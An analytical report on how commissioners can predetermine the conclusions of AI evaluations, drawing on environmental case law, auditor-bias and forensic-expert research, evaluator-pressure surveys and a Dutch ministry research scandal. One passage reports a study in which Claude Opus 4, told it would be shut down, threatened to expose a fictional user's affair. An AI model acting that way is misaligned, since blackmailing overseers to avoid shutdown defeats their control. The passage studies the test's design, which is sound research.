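# Protecting commissioned AI evaluations from pressure to reach a required conclusion

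## What makes an evaluation's conclusion predetermined, and what is lost?

An AI evaluation is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, whose findings other people use to make a decision. Governments order evaluations before they buy a system or release it to the public, and AI companies order them before they release a model. Sometimes whoever orders the evaluation needs a particular answer, because a minister has already announced the launch or a company has already promised its customers a date. The conclusion is predetermined if that need settles it before anyone examines the evidence, so that the evaluation could not have come out otherwise.

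The commissioner is the government body or company that orders the evaluation and will use its result. The assessor is the person or organisation that carries it out, inside the commissioner or outside it. The commissioner usually gives the assessor terms of reference, a written statement of the question, scope, evidence and deadline. The developer built the system being evaluated. The audience consists of the legislators, regulators, customers and journalists who rely on the report and mostly cannot repeat the work. The audience has the most to lose from a predetermined conclusion because, unlike the commissioner, it doesn't know how the conclusion was reached.

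One organisation can hold several of these roles. At a 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said the standard practice is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025) reports an example from Campbell Brown, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI models. She said that while politicians were complaining about "woke AI", the major model companies declared their systems unbiased based on their own internal reviews. Those reviews may have been honest, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were.

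In a capability test, assessors set tasks to measure what an AI system can do, such as break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. In a safety test, they look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or acting outside the assigned job. Assessors also review a developer's own risk report, which argues that the system's dangers are acceptable, and check whether the evidence and the company's safety procedures support that argument. The results can lead a developer to add restrictions, disclose a problem or postpone a release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In September 2026, at a meeting with President Trump, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform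 rules yet govern outside evaluators, who have far less power than the companies they assess.

### Ordered answers, loaded questions, missing reports and honest mistakes

The most obvious way to predetermine an evaluation's conclusion is to order it. Suppose a health ministry hires a firm to assess a chatbot that will sort patients by urgency, and the contract lists a certificate of safety among the deliverables, due by 1 June. However carefully the firm tests the chatbot, the contract already requires it to certify that the chatbot is safe. A remark about next year's contract can have the same effect as a written order.

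A commissioner can also leave the assessor free but choose a question or threshold that allows only one answer. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half the tasks in a hacking test. It learns that its new model completes 55%, and it raises the threshold to 60%. The assessor then truthfully reports that the model falls below the threshold. The scope of an evaluation can predetermine its conclusion too. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught a recent incident involving the company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, as it is moving into the business of working inside developers. Still, a narrow scope can have this effect even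 if the developer has no bad motive. If the terms of reference cover only the final version, the assessor can write nothing about earlier versions except "we found no such incident".

Loaded questions can also favour a finding of danger. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that the user planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, says the team set out to build a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" and closed off the model's other options one by one, for example by adding a line that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. Researchers in this field defend such work as a way of learning what a model will attempt in particular circumstances. That seems right,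 and the result is informative about whether the model can be driven to blackmail. But it would be a predetermined answer to how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use, and much of the press coverage blurred the two questions.

Commissioners can also get the answer they need without influencing any single evaluation. A company that orders five evaluations and publishes only the two favourable ones misleads its audience, even if all five assessors did honest work. A company can also prevent unfavourable evaluations from happening. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI startup that offered a prominent law school a licence that barred it from conducting any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. Had it stayed, the only evaluations of the product at the school would have been those the startup chose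 to supply.

An honest assessor can also get the answer wrong. A common cause is that test questions leak into the model's training data, so the model scores better than it will in real use. Nobody sought that result, and another assessor with new questions would probably find the mistake. Honest error is a large problem in AI evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. The remedy for honest error is better science. But better science does little against a commissioner who picks the question or holds back the report, so preventing predetermined conclusions requires limiting the commissioner's power over the answer.

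### Where the law draws the line

Courts have worked on this distinction for decades, because governments routinely commission analyses of projects they already favour. In the United States, most of the cases arise under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency may start with a short environmental assessment, and if that shows no significant impact, it can skip the much longer environmental impact statement.

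The best-known case concerns the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, who wanted to resume hunting after seventy years. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to seek a quota for the tribe from the International Whaling Commission. It did not circulate a draft environmental assessment until August 1997. In October it renewed the agreement, and four days later it issued the final assessment with a finding of no significant impact. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the assessment came too late. By signing, NOAA had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the judges thought it highly likely that this had slanted the assessment. They worried that a new assessment might also become a case of "first-the-verdict, then-the-trial",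 but they ordered one.

The ruling is narrow, since the majority accepted that an agency may have a preferred course of action before it starts its analysis, and that officials need not be impartial in their own minds. NOAA could have made its promise to the tribe conditional on the outcome of the study, but it did not. A ministry that signs a contract to deploy an AI system, with no exit if the safety evaluation goes badly, is in the same position as NOAA.

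Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. Of course the agency knew what answer it wanted, he wrote, but the court should have asked whether anything was wrong with the assessment itself, and the majority had identified nothing. He warned that if courts punish agencies for recording a preference, agencies will stop recording it and move to "winks and nods", choosing assessors whose known views guarantee the result. Later events give some support to both sides. The government's next assessment also found no significant impact, and the Associated Press reported in *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002) that the same court rejected that one too, this time because the analysis had not adequately determined the effect on the local whale population.

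The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2010) later made the test explicit in a dispute over the release of captive-bred falcons in New Mexico. It held that predetermination occurs only when an agency "irreversibly and irretrievably commits itself" to a plan that depends on the analysis producing a certain outcome, before it has completed that analysis. Seriously contemplating the outcome is not enough, and the court let the falcon plan stand. The judges contrasted it with their earlier highway case, *Davis v. Mineta*, in which a contract required a contractor to prepare a finding of no significant impact, and to get it approved and signed, by a fixed date. That arrangement is almost the same as the chatbot certificate described above. The court also looked for evidence of a commitment in emails, meeting minutes and agreements, whereas another appeals court had preferred to judge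 mainly the finished study. The difference matters because a well-written report can conceal an order to reach its conclusion.

Neither version of the commitment test catches a loaded question, but a separate rule does, as *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025) shows. The Forest Service wanted to expand visitor facilities at the Mendenhall Glacier in Alaska. Its statement of the project's purpose included the need to accommodate 2% more visitors each year, reaching a million by 2050, so all six expansion plans it compared assumed that growth. The agency called the figure a fact, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska called it a policy choice, because visits could reach that level only if the agency authorised more commercial tours. The court found the resulting visitor capacity "preordained". Government lawyers argued that predetermination requires an irreversible commitment.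 The judge set this argument aside because that standard concerns a study's timing, which nobody disputed.

Both American rules now have weaker legal support. In May 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies in NEPA cases. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises project sponsors, reviews dozens of decisions that applied the ruling and finds that agencies won over 80% of them. It lists the Alaska judgment among the exceptions. In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), finalized its repeal of the regulations from which the Ninth Circuit had derived its commitment test. One of them had barred agencies from using impact statements to "rationalize or justify decisions already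 made". The statute still requires scientific integrity, and individual agencies have been writing their own procedures. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether the old case law still applies under those procedures.

In English public law, predetermination depends on the decision-maker's state of mind. Leeds City Council's *Draft briefing note on bias and predetermination* says councillors may be predisposed towards a view, but predetermination occurs when they close their minds to any other possibility. In the leading case, a 2008 planning dispute called *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council*, the Court of Appeal ruled that apparent bias does not make a planning permission unlawful unless members decided with closed minds or, as New Law Journal's *Judicial Review* (2008) summarises it, the circumstances show a real enough risk that they did. To have an open mind, according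 to Lord Justice Rix, councillors must consider everything relevant and "be prepared to change their views if persuaded that they should" (quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Abiding by the rules*).

Parliament later wrote part of this into section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011*, under which a court may not infer a closed mind just because a decision-maker had earlier indicated a view. The protection is generous. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW, a judge held in 2014 that it covered an email in which a committee chairman told party colleagues how to vote, because the tone was not "so strident" as to remove their discretion. Challenges can still succeed, and the Law Gazette points to a 2015 case against Wiltshire Council in which the judge quashed a decision. But section 25 applies only to members and co-opted members of an authority, not to officials or hired consultants. There is good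 reason to hold assessors to a stricter standard than councillors, because voters choose councillors partly for their opinions and clients do not commission safety tests to learn the assessor's opinions.

### What a report is worth if someone may have dictated it

A court can order an agency to hand over its emails and contracts, but readers of an AI evaluation usually have only the report, so they have to guess how likely it is that the commissioner fixed the answer. How much weight they should give the report's conclusion depends on that guess.

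Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and the assessor reports one or the other. Let p be the chance that the commissioner dictated "safe". Otherwise the assessor is honest, and reports "safe" for 95% of safe systems and, by mistake, for 10% of unsafe ones. (These percentages are invented for illustration.) The strength of the report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

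(p + 0.95(1 − p)) / (p + 0.10(1 − p))

With no dictation the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. At p = 0.5 it is 0.975/0.55, or about 1.8. Multiplying the reader's prior odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives their updated odds. Someone who thought the system 70% likely to be safe starts at odds of 7 to 3, and an honest "safe" report raises those to about 22 to 1, or 96%. The last column of the table shows how many of 300 hypothetical unsafe systems would receive a "safe" report.

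| Chance that the commissioner dictated "safe" | Likelihood ratio of a "safe" report | A 70% belief in safety becomes | Unsafe systems reported "safe", out of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 | 96% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 92% | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 81% | 165 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72% | 273 |

Most of the loss occurs while p is still small. A one-in-ten suspicion that the conclusion was dictated cuts the ratio nearly in half, because honest assessors rarely pass an unsafe system, so even a few dictated passes can outnumber their mistaken ones. At p = 0.9 the reader learns almost nothing from a pass, and the commissioner has paid for a document that should barely change the mind of anyone who knows how it was produced.

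An "unsafe" report, by contrast, goes against the commissioner's interest and stays fully informative even when the process is heavily compromised, because only an honest assessor issues one. Its probability is 0.90(1 − p) for an unsafe system and 0.05(1 − p) for a safe one, so the (1 − p) cancels and the ratio is 18 whatever p is. A reader who initially put the probability that the system was unsafe at 30% should raise it to 89% after such a report. Pressure does make these reports rarer. At p = 0.5, assessors flag only 135 of the 300 unsafe systems, against 270 with no pressure.

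Judges make rough versions of this adjustment. In a 2008 case over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Supreme Court declined to rely on research about jury awards because Exxon had partly funded it. The Tenth Circuit refused to discount falcon studies by the wildlife agency and its conservation partner in the same way, reasoning that they were very different from research a company had paid for to help its own lawsuit. In the terms used here, the judges treated p as much lower for the falcon studies.

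The calculation uses the same probability of dictation for good and bad systems, but a commissioner has more reason to pressure the assessor when the system is bad. Suppose commissioners dictate "safe" for half of the unsafe systems and never for the safe ones. If 30% of systems are unsafe, they interfere in only 15% of evaluations, yet the ratio for a "safe" report drops to 1.7 and the ratio for an "unsafe" report falls from 18 to 9. The calculation also applies only when the commissioner wants to hear "safe". A government looking for grounds to exclude a supplier wants the opposite, and then the "safe" report is the one to trust. A reader who doesn't know which conclusion the commissioner wants cannot use the asymmetry.

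Extra reports help less when assessors face shared pressure. If the commissioner pressures each of five assessors independently, with p = 0.5 for each, five "safe" reports have a combined ratio of about 17. If a single decision determines whether all five are pressured, the combined ratio is about 1.8, the same as for one report.

The figures for the honest assessor are probably generous as well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems grow more complex. An assessor who passes 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones produces a ratio of only 2, even without pressure. The calculation also assumes that the audience sees every report, which is false when a commissioner publishes selectively.

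## How does pressure reach the people who do the assessment?

Commissioners can shift an evaluation's result through any of the ordinary decisions involved in commissioning it, from whom to hire to when to publish. They therefore rarely need to order an assessor to write "safe", and few do. The assessor may not recognise any of these decisions as pressure, and an investigator who reads the files afterwards may find nothing improper.

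| Stage | What the commissioner does | What the assessor sees | Why it may leave no written trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of assessor | Hires someone whose past reports were mild | An invitation, or silence | Nobody has to explain a preference for one qualified bidder over another |
| Terms of reference | Picks questions, samples or thresholds that favour one answer | A brief that looks like ordinary scoping | The brief does not list the questions the commissioner left out |
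| Access to evidence | Supplies data late, in part or for a few days | Gaps and delays with plausible excuses | Obstruction looks the same as a busy office |
| Money and repeat work | Gives the next contract to assessors who pleased it | A client worth keeping | A contract that nobody offers produces no paperwork |
| Career prospects | Promotes or recruits agreeable people and sidelines others | What happened to colleagues | Personnel decisions always have several possible reasons |
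| Comments on drafts | Asks for softer wording or cuts | Comments, some of which correct real errors | Officials can ask by phone, and readers see only the final text |
| Release | Delays, shelves or selectively summarises the report | Silence after delivery | The audience does not know the report exists |

### From hiring to publication

In American courts, prosecutors and defence lawyers look for forensic psychologists likely to support their side, and the psychologists they hire do tend to favour it. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that patterns in real cases cannot show whether the lawyers picked people who already leaned their way or the hiring changed them. There are weak signs of something similar in government research. In *Evaluation under contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students on a research course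 at the London School of Economics, rated over 200 published evaluations commissioned by British government bodies. It rated 52% of the reports by university academics as positive, 58% of those by private consultants and 62% of those by the government's own researchers, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Terms of reference seem to matter more. The group also emailed 357 academics who had worked on government evaluations, and 204 replied. Reports supported the policy in 50% of cases where the department had set the questions, 57% where the two sides wrote them together, and 23% where the researchers wrote them. One researcher said the department had made clear at the start that the report was meant to show that a programme was cost-effective. Another described officials replacing the entire sample of case studies with one that favoured people sympathetic to the policy. Pressure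 may not explain the whole gap, since departments may write tighter questions for programmes they already know to be working, and academics who choose their own questions may prefer critical ones. But the gap is the clearest statistical effect in the study, and it comes from a stage before anyone has collected data.

A small budget can also bias an evaluation in the programme's favour. Evaluators without the money or time for a control group often ask participants whether they liked the programme, and the answers tend to make it look better than it is.

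Even an honest assessor can report only what the commissioner gives them the time and access to find. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examine its Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days, according to NPR, although a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. A fixed release date would be enough to cause this, even if OpenAI did not want a particular answer. The lack of time still makes a reassuring result more likely, because a rushed assessor is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist. The public knows how little time SecureBio had only because SecureBio published the dates.

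Auditors rely on repeat work from the companies whose books they check, because those companies choose and pay them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, report that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical audit. Auditors who know this face contingent payment, meaning a reward that depends on what the assessor finds, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. Some firms also underprice audits in the hope of selling the client other services later, and by 1999 the major firms earned 66% of their revenue from work other than audits. A large firm can usually afford to lose one client, but the partner in charge of the account may not be able to. Moore and his co-authors concede that there is only indirect evidence that hiring and firing damages audit quality.

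Commissioners sometimes explicitly threaten evaluators with the loss of future work. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, asked American commissioners how they had reacted to evaluations that dissatisfied them. Of the 18 who answered, four had made this threat at least once. In AI, the consulting firm Accenture has evaluators working inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and it has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

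Career pressure works largely by example. In August 2025 the US government dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after accusing the bureau of releasing "rigged" data. Jackson (2025), as president of the American Evaluation Association, called the dismissal a warning. Government analysts elsewhere could infer, without receiving any instruction, that unwelcome findings might put their own jobs at risk. Assessors outside government can also be influenced by the hope of a job. Auditors at all levels take jobs with the companies they audit, and an auditor who wants such a job has a reason to be agreeable years before receiving an offer.

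Commissioners normally see a draft, and they should, because outsiders get facts wrong. But 52% of the academics in the British survey said the department had asked for substantial changes to their findings. Of the 89 who answered a question about how they had responded, 74% reached a compromise, 20% simply made the changes and 5% refused. One academic described an official who demanded an extra set of figures four days before the final report, disliked the results and wanted them deleted. The official's team then emailed and phoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

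These negotiations had less effect than one might expect. Researchers who compromised wrote supportive reports 52% of the time, compared with 46% for those who were not asked to compromise, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of those who commented said they accepted changes to wording but not to substance. That may well be true, but academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure, and the LSE GV314 Group itself advises some caution about their accounts.

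After the assessor delivers a report, the commissioner can choose not to publish it. One British academic wrote that a study commissioned under the Labour government was "buried" after the coalition took over. One American commissioner had threatened not to publish. An assessor who knows that an unwelcome report may never be published could reasonably decide that a softer one will do more good, and no document would record that decision.

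### Why honest assessors lean towards the client

Assessors can resist pressure they notice, but Moore and colleagues argue that most professionals don't notice it. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinise contrary evidence more harshly, and experiments have found the same habit in professional auditors. People are also more willing to accept a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and auditors accept or reject accounts that their clients have drawn up. An assessor who reviews an AI developer's own risk report is in much the same position.

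Small concessions then build on each other. In the article's example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. When the client goes slightly further in the second year, the auditor doesn't object, because that would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth year they are hiding it together. The article's term for this process, in which nobody decided at the start to be corrupt, is moral seduction.

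In 2000 an accounting industry representative told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that auditors "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He probably meant it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The paper concludes that the participants believed their own biased assessments. If that is right, an assessor's sincerity is very weak evidence that the assessment is unbiased.

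Unconscious bias also explains why investigators find no proof. At its 2000 hearings, the SEC looked for an email or memo that would prove intentional bias, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. An unconsciously biased auditor never writes such a memo. Judges who search an agency's emails for an irreversible commitment, as the Tenth Circuit did in the falcon case, would catch a promise to deliver a particular finding but would miss unconscious bias.

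Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but a weak one. It tells readers that a conflict exists, but it doesn't change how the assessor reads the evidence, and readers still have to guess how far to discount the conclusion. It may even make the assessor's judgment worse. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, describe earlier research in which disclosure seemed to give advisers moral licence to pursue their own interests. In 2000, after heavy lobbying, the SEC let auditors go on selling consulting services to audit clients as long as the companies disclosed the fees. The rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

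Defenders of the old system answered that accounting firms have strong reasons to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Moore and his co-authors reply that lawsuits are distant and uncertain while a displeased client is immediate, and that the partner on the account has different interests from the firm. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether consulting fees bias audits. Data from real audits may never settle this, because companies choose their auditors, and those that buy consulting from them differ in other ways from those that don't.

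### The same files for two clients

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided the problem by assigning each expert a client. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in assessing whether sex offenders will reoffend. In return, the experts agreed to come back some weeks later and score case files for pay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the researchers falsely told some experts that they were working for a prosecution unit and others that they were working for the public defender. Each expert met a supposed attorney for that side, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work, and each received $400. All the experts scored the same four real case files.

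The study's 108 experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires a good deal of judgment about the offender's personality, while the Static-99R is more structured and leaves less room for opinion. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores on both, and the gap was wider on the PCL-R. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of that size means the average prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did.

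According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the average gap between prosecution and defence experts' PCL-R scores was about three points in three of the four cases. In nearly a third of the possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the gap was more than six points. The scale runs to 40, and evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as dangerous, so a six-point difference can move an offender across that threshold.

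The experiment probably understates what happens in practice. One meeting, a modest fee and a hint of future work are much weaker pressures than months on a legal team. According to Palo Alto University, the two sides' average PCL-R scores in real trials were about 24 and 18, a gap roughly double that in the experiment. Lawyers' choice of experts or longer exposure to the case could explain the rest of the gap.

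The researchers had no neutral group, so they could measure the gap between the sides but could not tell which side had moved. The experts volunteered for free training and may not be typical. The effect is also an average, and Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed it. So no one can tell from an individual score whether allegiance produced it.

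The experts were no better at spotting the bias. When the researchers later sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it, the experts named people unlike themselves, Pacific Standard reports. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

More structured tests should help, but they leave the assessor free to choose how to present the result. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports that, for the same kind of score, defence evaluators were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates, which make an offender look safer, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates. AI testers have similar freedom. If a model fails a hacking task on its first attempt but succeeds once in ten attempts, a tester could accurately report either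 result.

### How often evaluators report pressure

In the best-known survey, *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of over 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, whose work is mostly unrelated to AI. Of the 37% who replied, 42% had at some time been pressured to misrepresent their findings, and 70% of that group had been pressured more than once. The request was usually to make results look more positive or less negative. Respondents thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes.

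The 42% figure is uncertain because only 37% of the people sent the questionnaire replied. The true share would be about 16% if none of the others had ever faced pressure, and about 79% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody knows whether 42% is too high or too low. Evaluators with a grievance have more reason to reply, while those who gave in to pressure have less, and people who left the profession over it are no longer on the mailing list. The 42% also covers people's whole careers. The chance that pressure affects any single evaluation is presumably much lower, and a reader of one report needs that figure.

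Surveys elsewhere have had similar findings. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that around half of respondents in Switzerland had experienced pressure, 90% of them more than once, and that 60% had been asked to distort their results. *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared the American, British, German and Swiss surveys and found that the commissioner was the main source of influence in all four. Pressure seemed more common in Germany, though German evaluators were no more likely to give in. The ranking deserves little weight, because it rests on separate surveys and "pressure" is a subjective word. Two of these researchers acknowledge in Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) that evaluators and commissioners probably don't mean the same thing by it.

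The newer survey by Schmidli and colleagues questioned American commissioners, and 84% of those who answered admitted at least one kind of influence that the researchers class as destructive. This broad category includes renegotiating the fee and asking an evaluator to rephrase a judgment, which is sometimes a legitimate correction. The researchers emailed more than 56,000 possible commissioners but got only 62 usable cases, and the 84% is based on just 26 of them. None of the 32 commissioners who replied to the question recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure. Morris and Clark's respondents believed that the person applying pressure knew they were asking for misrepresentation in only about 40% of episodes. Much of this pressure may come from people who think they are giving helpful comments, and evaluators seldom tell them otherwise.

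Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, analyzed the text of evaluation reports instead of relying on self-reporting. They used a language model to classify nearly a million sentences from 1,082 reports by nine United Nations bodies, and calculated the share of judgments that were positive. In executive summaries, the share was about nine percentage points higher when the unit that ran the activity had commissioned the evaluation than when a central evaluation office had. The gap fell to about five points after controlling for the kind of activity and other differences between the bodies. Operating units may also commission evaluations of more successful work, which could explain some of the remaining gap. Whether member states or management controlled the evaluation office's budget and staff made no clear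 difference.

### What is known about AI evaluators

No comparable survey or experiment seems to exist for people who evaluate AI systems. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues examine proposals to license outside bodies to check AI systems. They say that AI developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. They list political and cognitive bias among evaluators as a subject that still needs research, and suggest building on the auditing literature, including the 2006 article by Moore and his co-authors. Chowdhury's organisation evaluates AI systems and could gain from a larger market for outside assessors, but the research does appear to be missing.

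The available evidence is about the conditions AI evaluators work in, which resemble those that cause trouble elsewhere. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. They depend on a handful of developers for access to unreleased models. Qualified people are scarce, so evaluators and developers' staff often have overlapping careers and friendships, and METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed such ties. Kalkar and colleagues add that the two groups tend to share ideas about which risks matter. This could bias results in either direction. An evaluator who wants to keep a developer's goodwill may go easy on a model, and one who entered the field out of fear of AI may be too quick to see danger in an ambiguous transcript.

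Kalkar and her co-authors think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to manage. The auditing evidence gives reason to doubt that disclosure works for financial conflicts, at least when evaluators disclose a conflict and then carry on with the work. Researchers could easily adapt Murrie's design to test AI evaluators. They could give all the evaluators the same model transcripts, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare how many dangerous incidents each group reported.

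## What happened when public bodies outside AI wanted a particular answer?

Surveys show how often evaluators feel pressure, but not what they and the commissioner said to each other. In three cases outside AI, emails or investigators' findings later became public, so readers can trace much of the pressure from person to person. The cases concern Dutch research on cannabis, a World Bank ranking of countries and an American intelligence assessment of a Venezuelan gang.

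### Cannabis research at the Dutch justice ministry

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has its own research institute, the WODC, which studies the ministry's policies and also hires universities and firms to study them. In 2010 a new government promised to turn coffeeshops, where cannabis sales are officially tolerated, into closed clubs for adults living in the Netherlands. The minister, Ivo Opstelten, wanted among other things to stop nuisance from drug tourists. The next government dropped the club requirement in late 2012 but still allowed a residents-only rule, and the WODC was evaluating both measures.

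The institute had protections on paper. A 1993 agreement gave it the freedom to publish its findings, and a supervisory committee, usually chaired by a professor, checked the quality of each study. Ministry officials could sit on the committee as experts, but not as the ministry's representatives.

Verhulp, Nauta and Wind (2018), in *De melding terecht* ("The Complaint Was Justified"), reconstructed what happened next from emails and interviews. In March 2013 a ministry official complained about the quality of a draft that he admitted he hadn't read, because the rules didn't allow him to. On 31 May, after the supervisory committee had approved the interim report, he warned that the subject was so politically sensitive that the minister would have to explain himself in parliament. He thought small wording changes could prevent this. In June the ministry refused to agree to the report. The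 lead researcher said its main objection was to her finding that most municipalities had no problem with drug tourists. Local officials had said the policy was aimed at a problem that didn't exist.

A ministry director then phoned the director of the WODC. Weeks earlier, the WODC's director had told the researcher, in capital letters, that the institute did not work for the policy people. After the call, he wanted a longer summary that covered the policy's other aims. The researcher says he also wanted her finding removed, but he denies asking her to delete anything. He assured the ministry in an email that he would keep the data but would not present it as criticism of the coalition agreement "out of the blue". He and the researcher argued so loudly that colleagues could hear them. A week later they settled on a compromise text drafted by a colleague.

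The researcher put her complaint in writing in March 2014. She discussed it with a confidential adviser, but the rules made the adviser's job impossible by requiring advisers both to pass on reports of wrongdoing and to protect the identity of the person making them. Her department head placed the letter in her personnel file and took no further action, which the head said was at the researcher's request. The researcher said she feared reprisals. In 2016 she took the complaint to the ministry's top civil servant, who addressed the director's treatment of her but not the alleged interference. Verhulp and his co-authors concluded that she had good grounds for suspecting wrongdoing, and that both the director and the top civil servant had handled her complaint without the necessary care. They left open whether improper influence had occurred.

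In December 2017 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* broadcast the complaint, which had reached the media without her involvement. The complaint alleged that senior officials had manipulated drug research for years. A month later, the first MP to speak in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, said that members had been fooled for years (*Onafhankelijkheid van het onderzoeksinstituut WODC*).

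The official findings were more modest. In *Betrouwbaar onderzoek* ("Reliable Research", 2018), Onderzoekscommissie WODC I, a committee led by Jacques Overgaauw, examined 16 incidents in three drug studies. It judged one improper, a failed attempt to influence which bidder would win the contract for a study of international law and cannabis. It called two more "not proper". In one, an official passed a confidential draft chapter to her superior, who had asked whether he could get it through a "back door". In the other, she pressed for the removal of a passage on harm reduction, which means making drug use less dangerous instead of trying to stop it. The researchers dropped the term but kept the substance. The committee found no sign that the minister had steered results and judged all three reports reliable.

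It also cleared the rewriting of the cannabis-pass summary because it judged the new passage more balanced and fairer to everyone the researchers had interviewed. That may be right, but the change began with a phone call made after the supervisory committee had approved the report, and people who read only the published version could not have known that. In written questions, MPs in the Tweede Kamer also objected that the investigating committee had relied on emails, although officials had often put pressure on the whistleblower in conversation. The committee did interview those involved, but years later, and memories of a phone call are much weaker evidence than a written message.

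A separate committee under Marc Hertogh examined the whole institute and reached harsher conclusions. Its report, Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* (2019) ("Uncomfortable Research"), described a recurring pattern in which some ministry staff tried to influence studies. Just over a quarter of the WODC researchers who completed the committee's survey had experienced unwanted influence in the previous two years. Researchers usually resisted, but the committee thought it plausible that at least a few studies had been improperly influenced, mostly on politically sensitive subjects. It found no sign of large-scale changes, but that finding is limited because the committee didn't check the content of the roughly 1,640 studies produced since 2000.

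Hertogh's committee also explained why the existing rule had done so little. Since 2016 a protocol had prohibited officials from ordering changes to methods or findings, but they instead made requests in meetings, called researchers to account or went to their bosses. In one file the committee examined, an evaluation of a law on court fees, staff argued at length over what the law was meant to achieve until the director sent them a letter stating its purpose. How an evaluation defines a law's purpose largely determines whether it finds that the law worked. Fewer than a quarter of the institute's staff said that before the broadcast they had known the protocol well.

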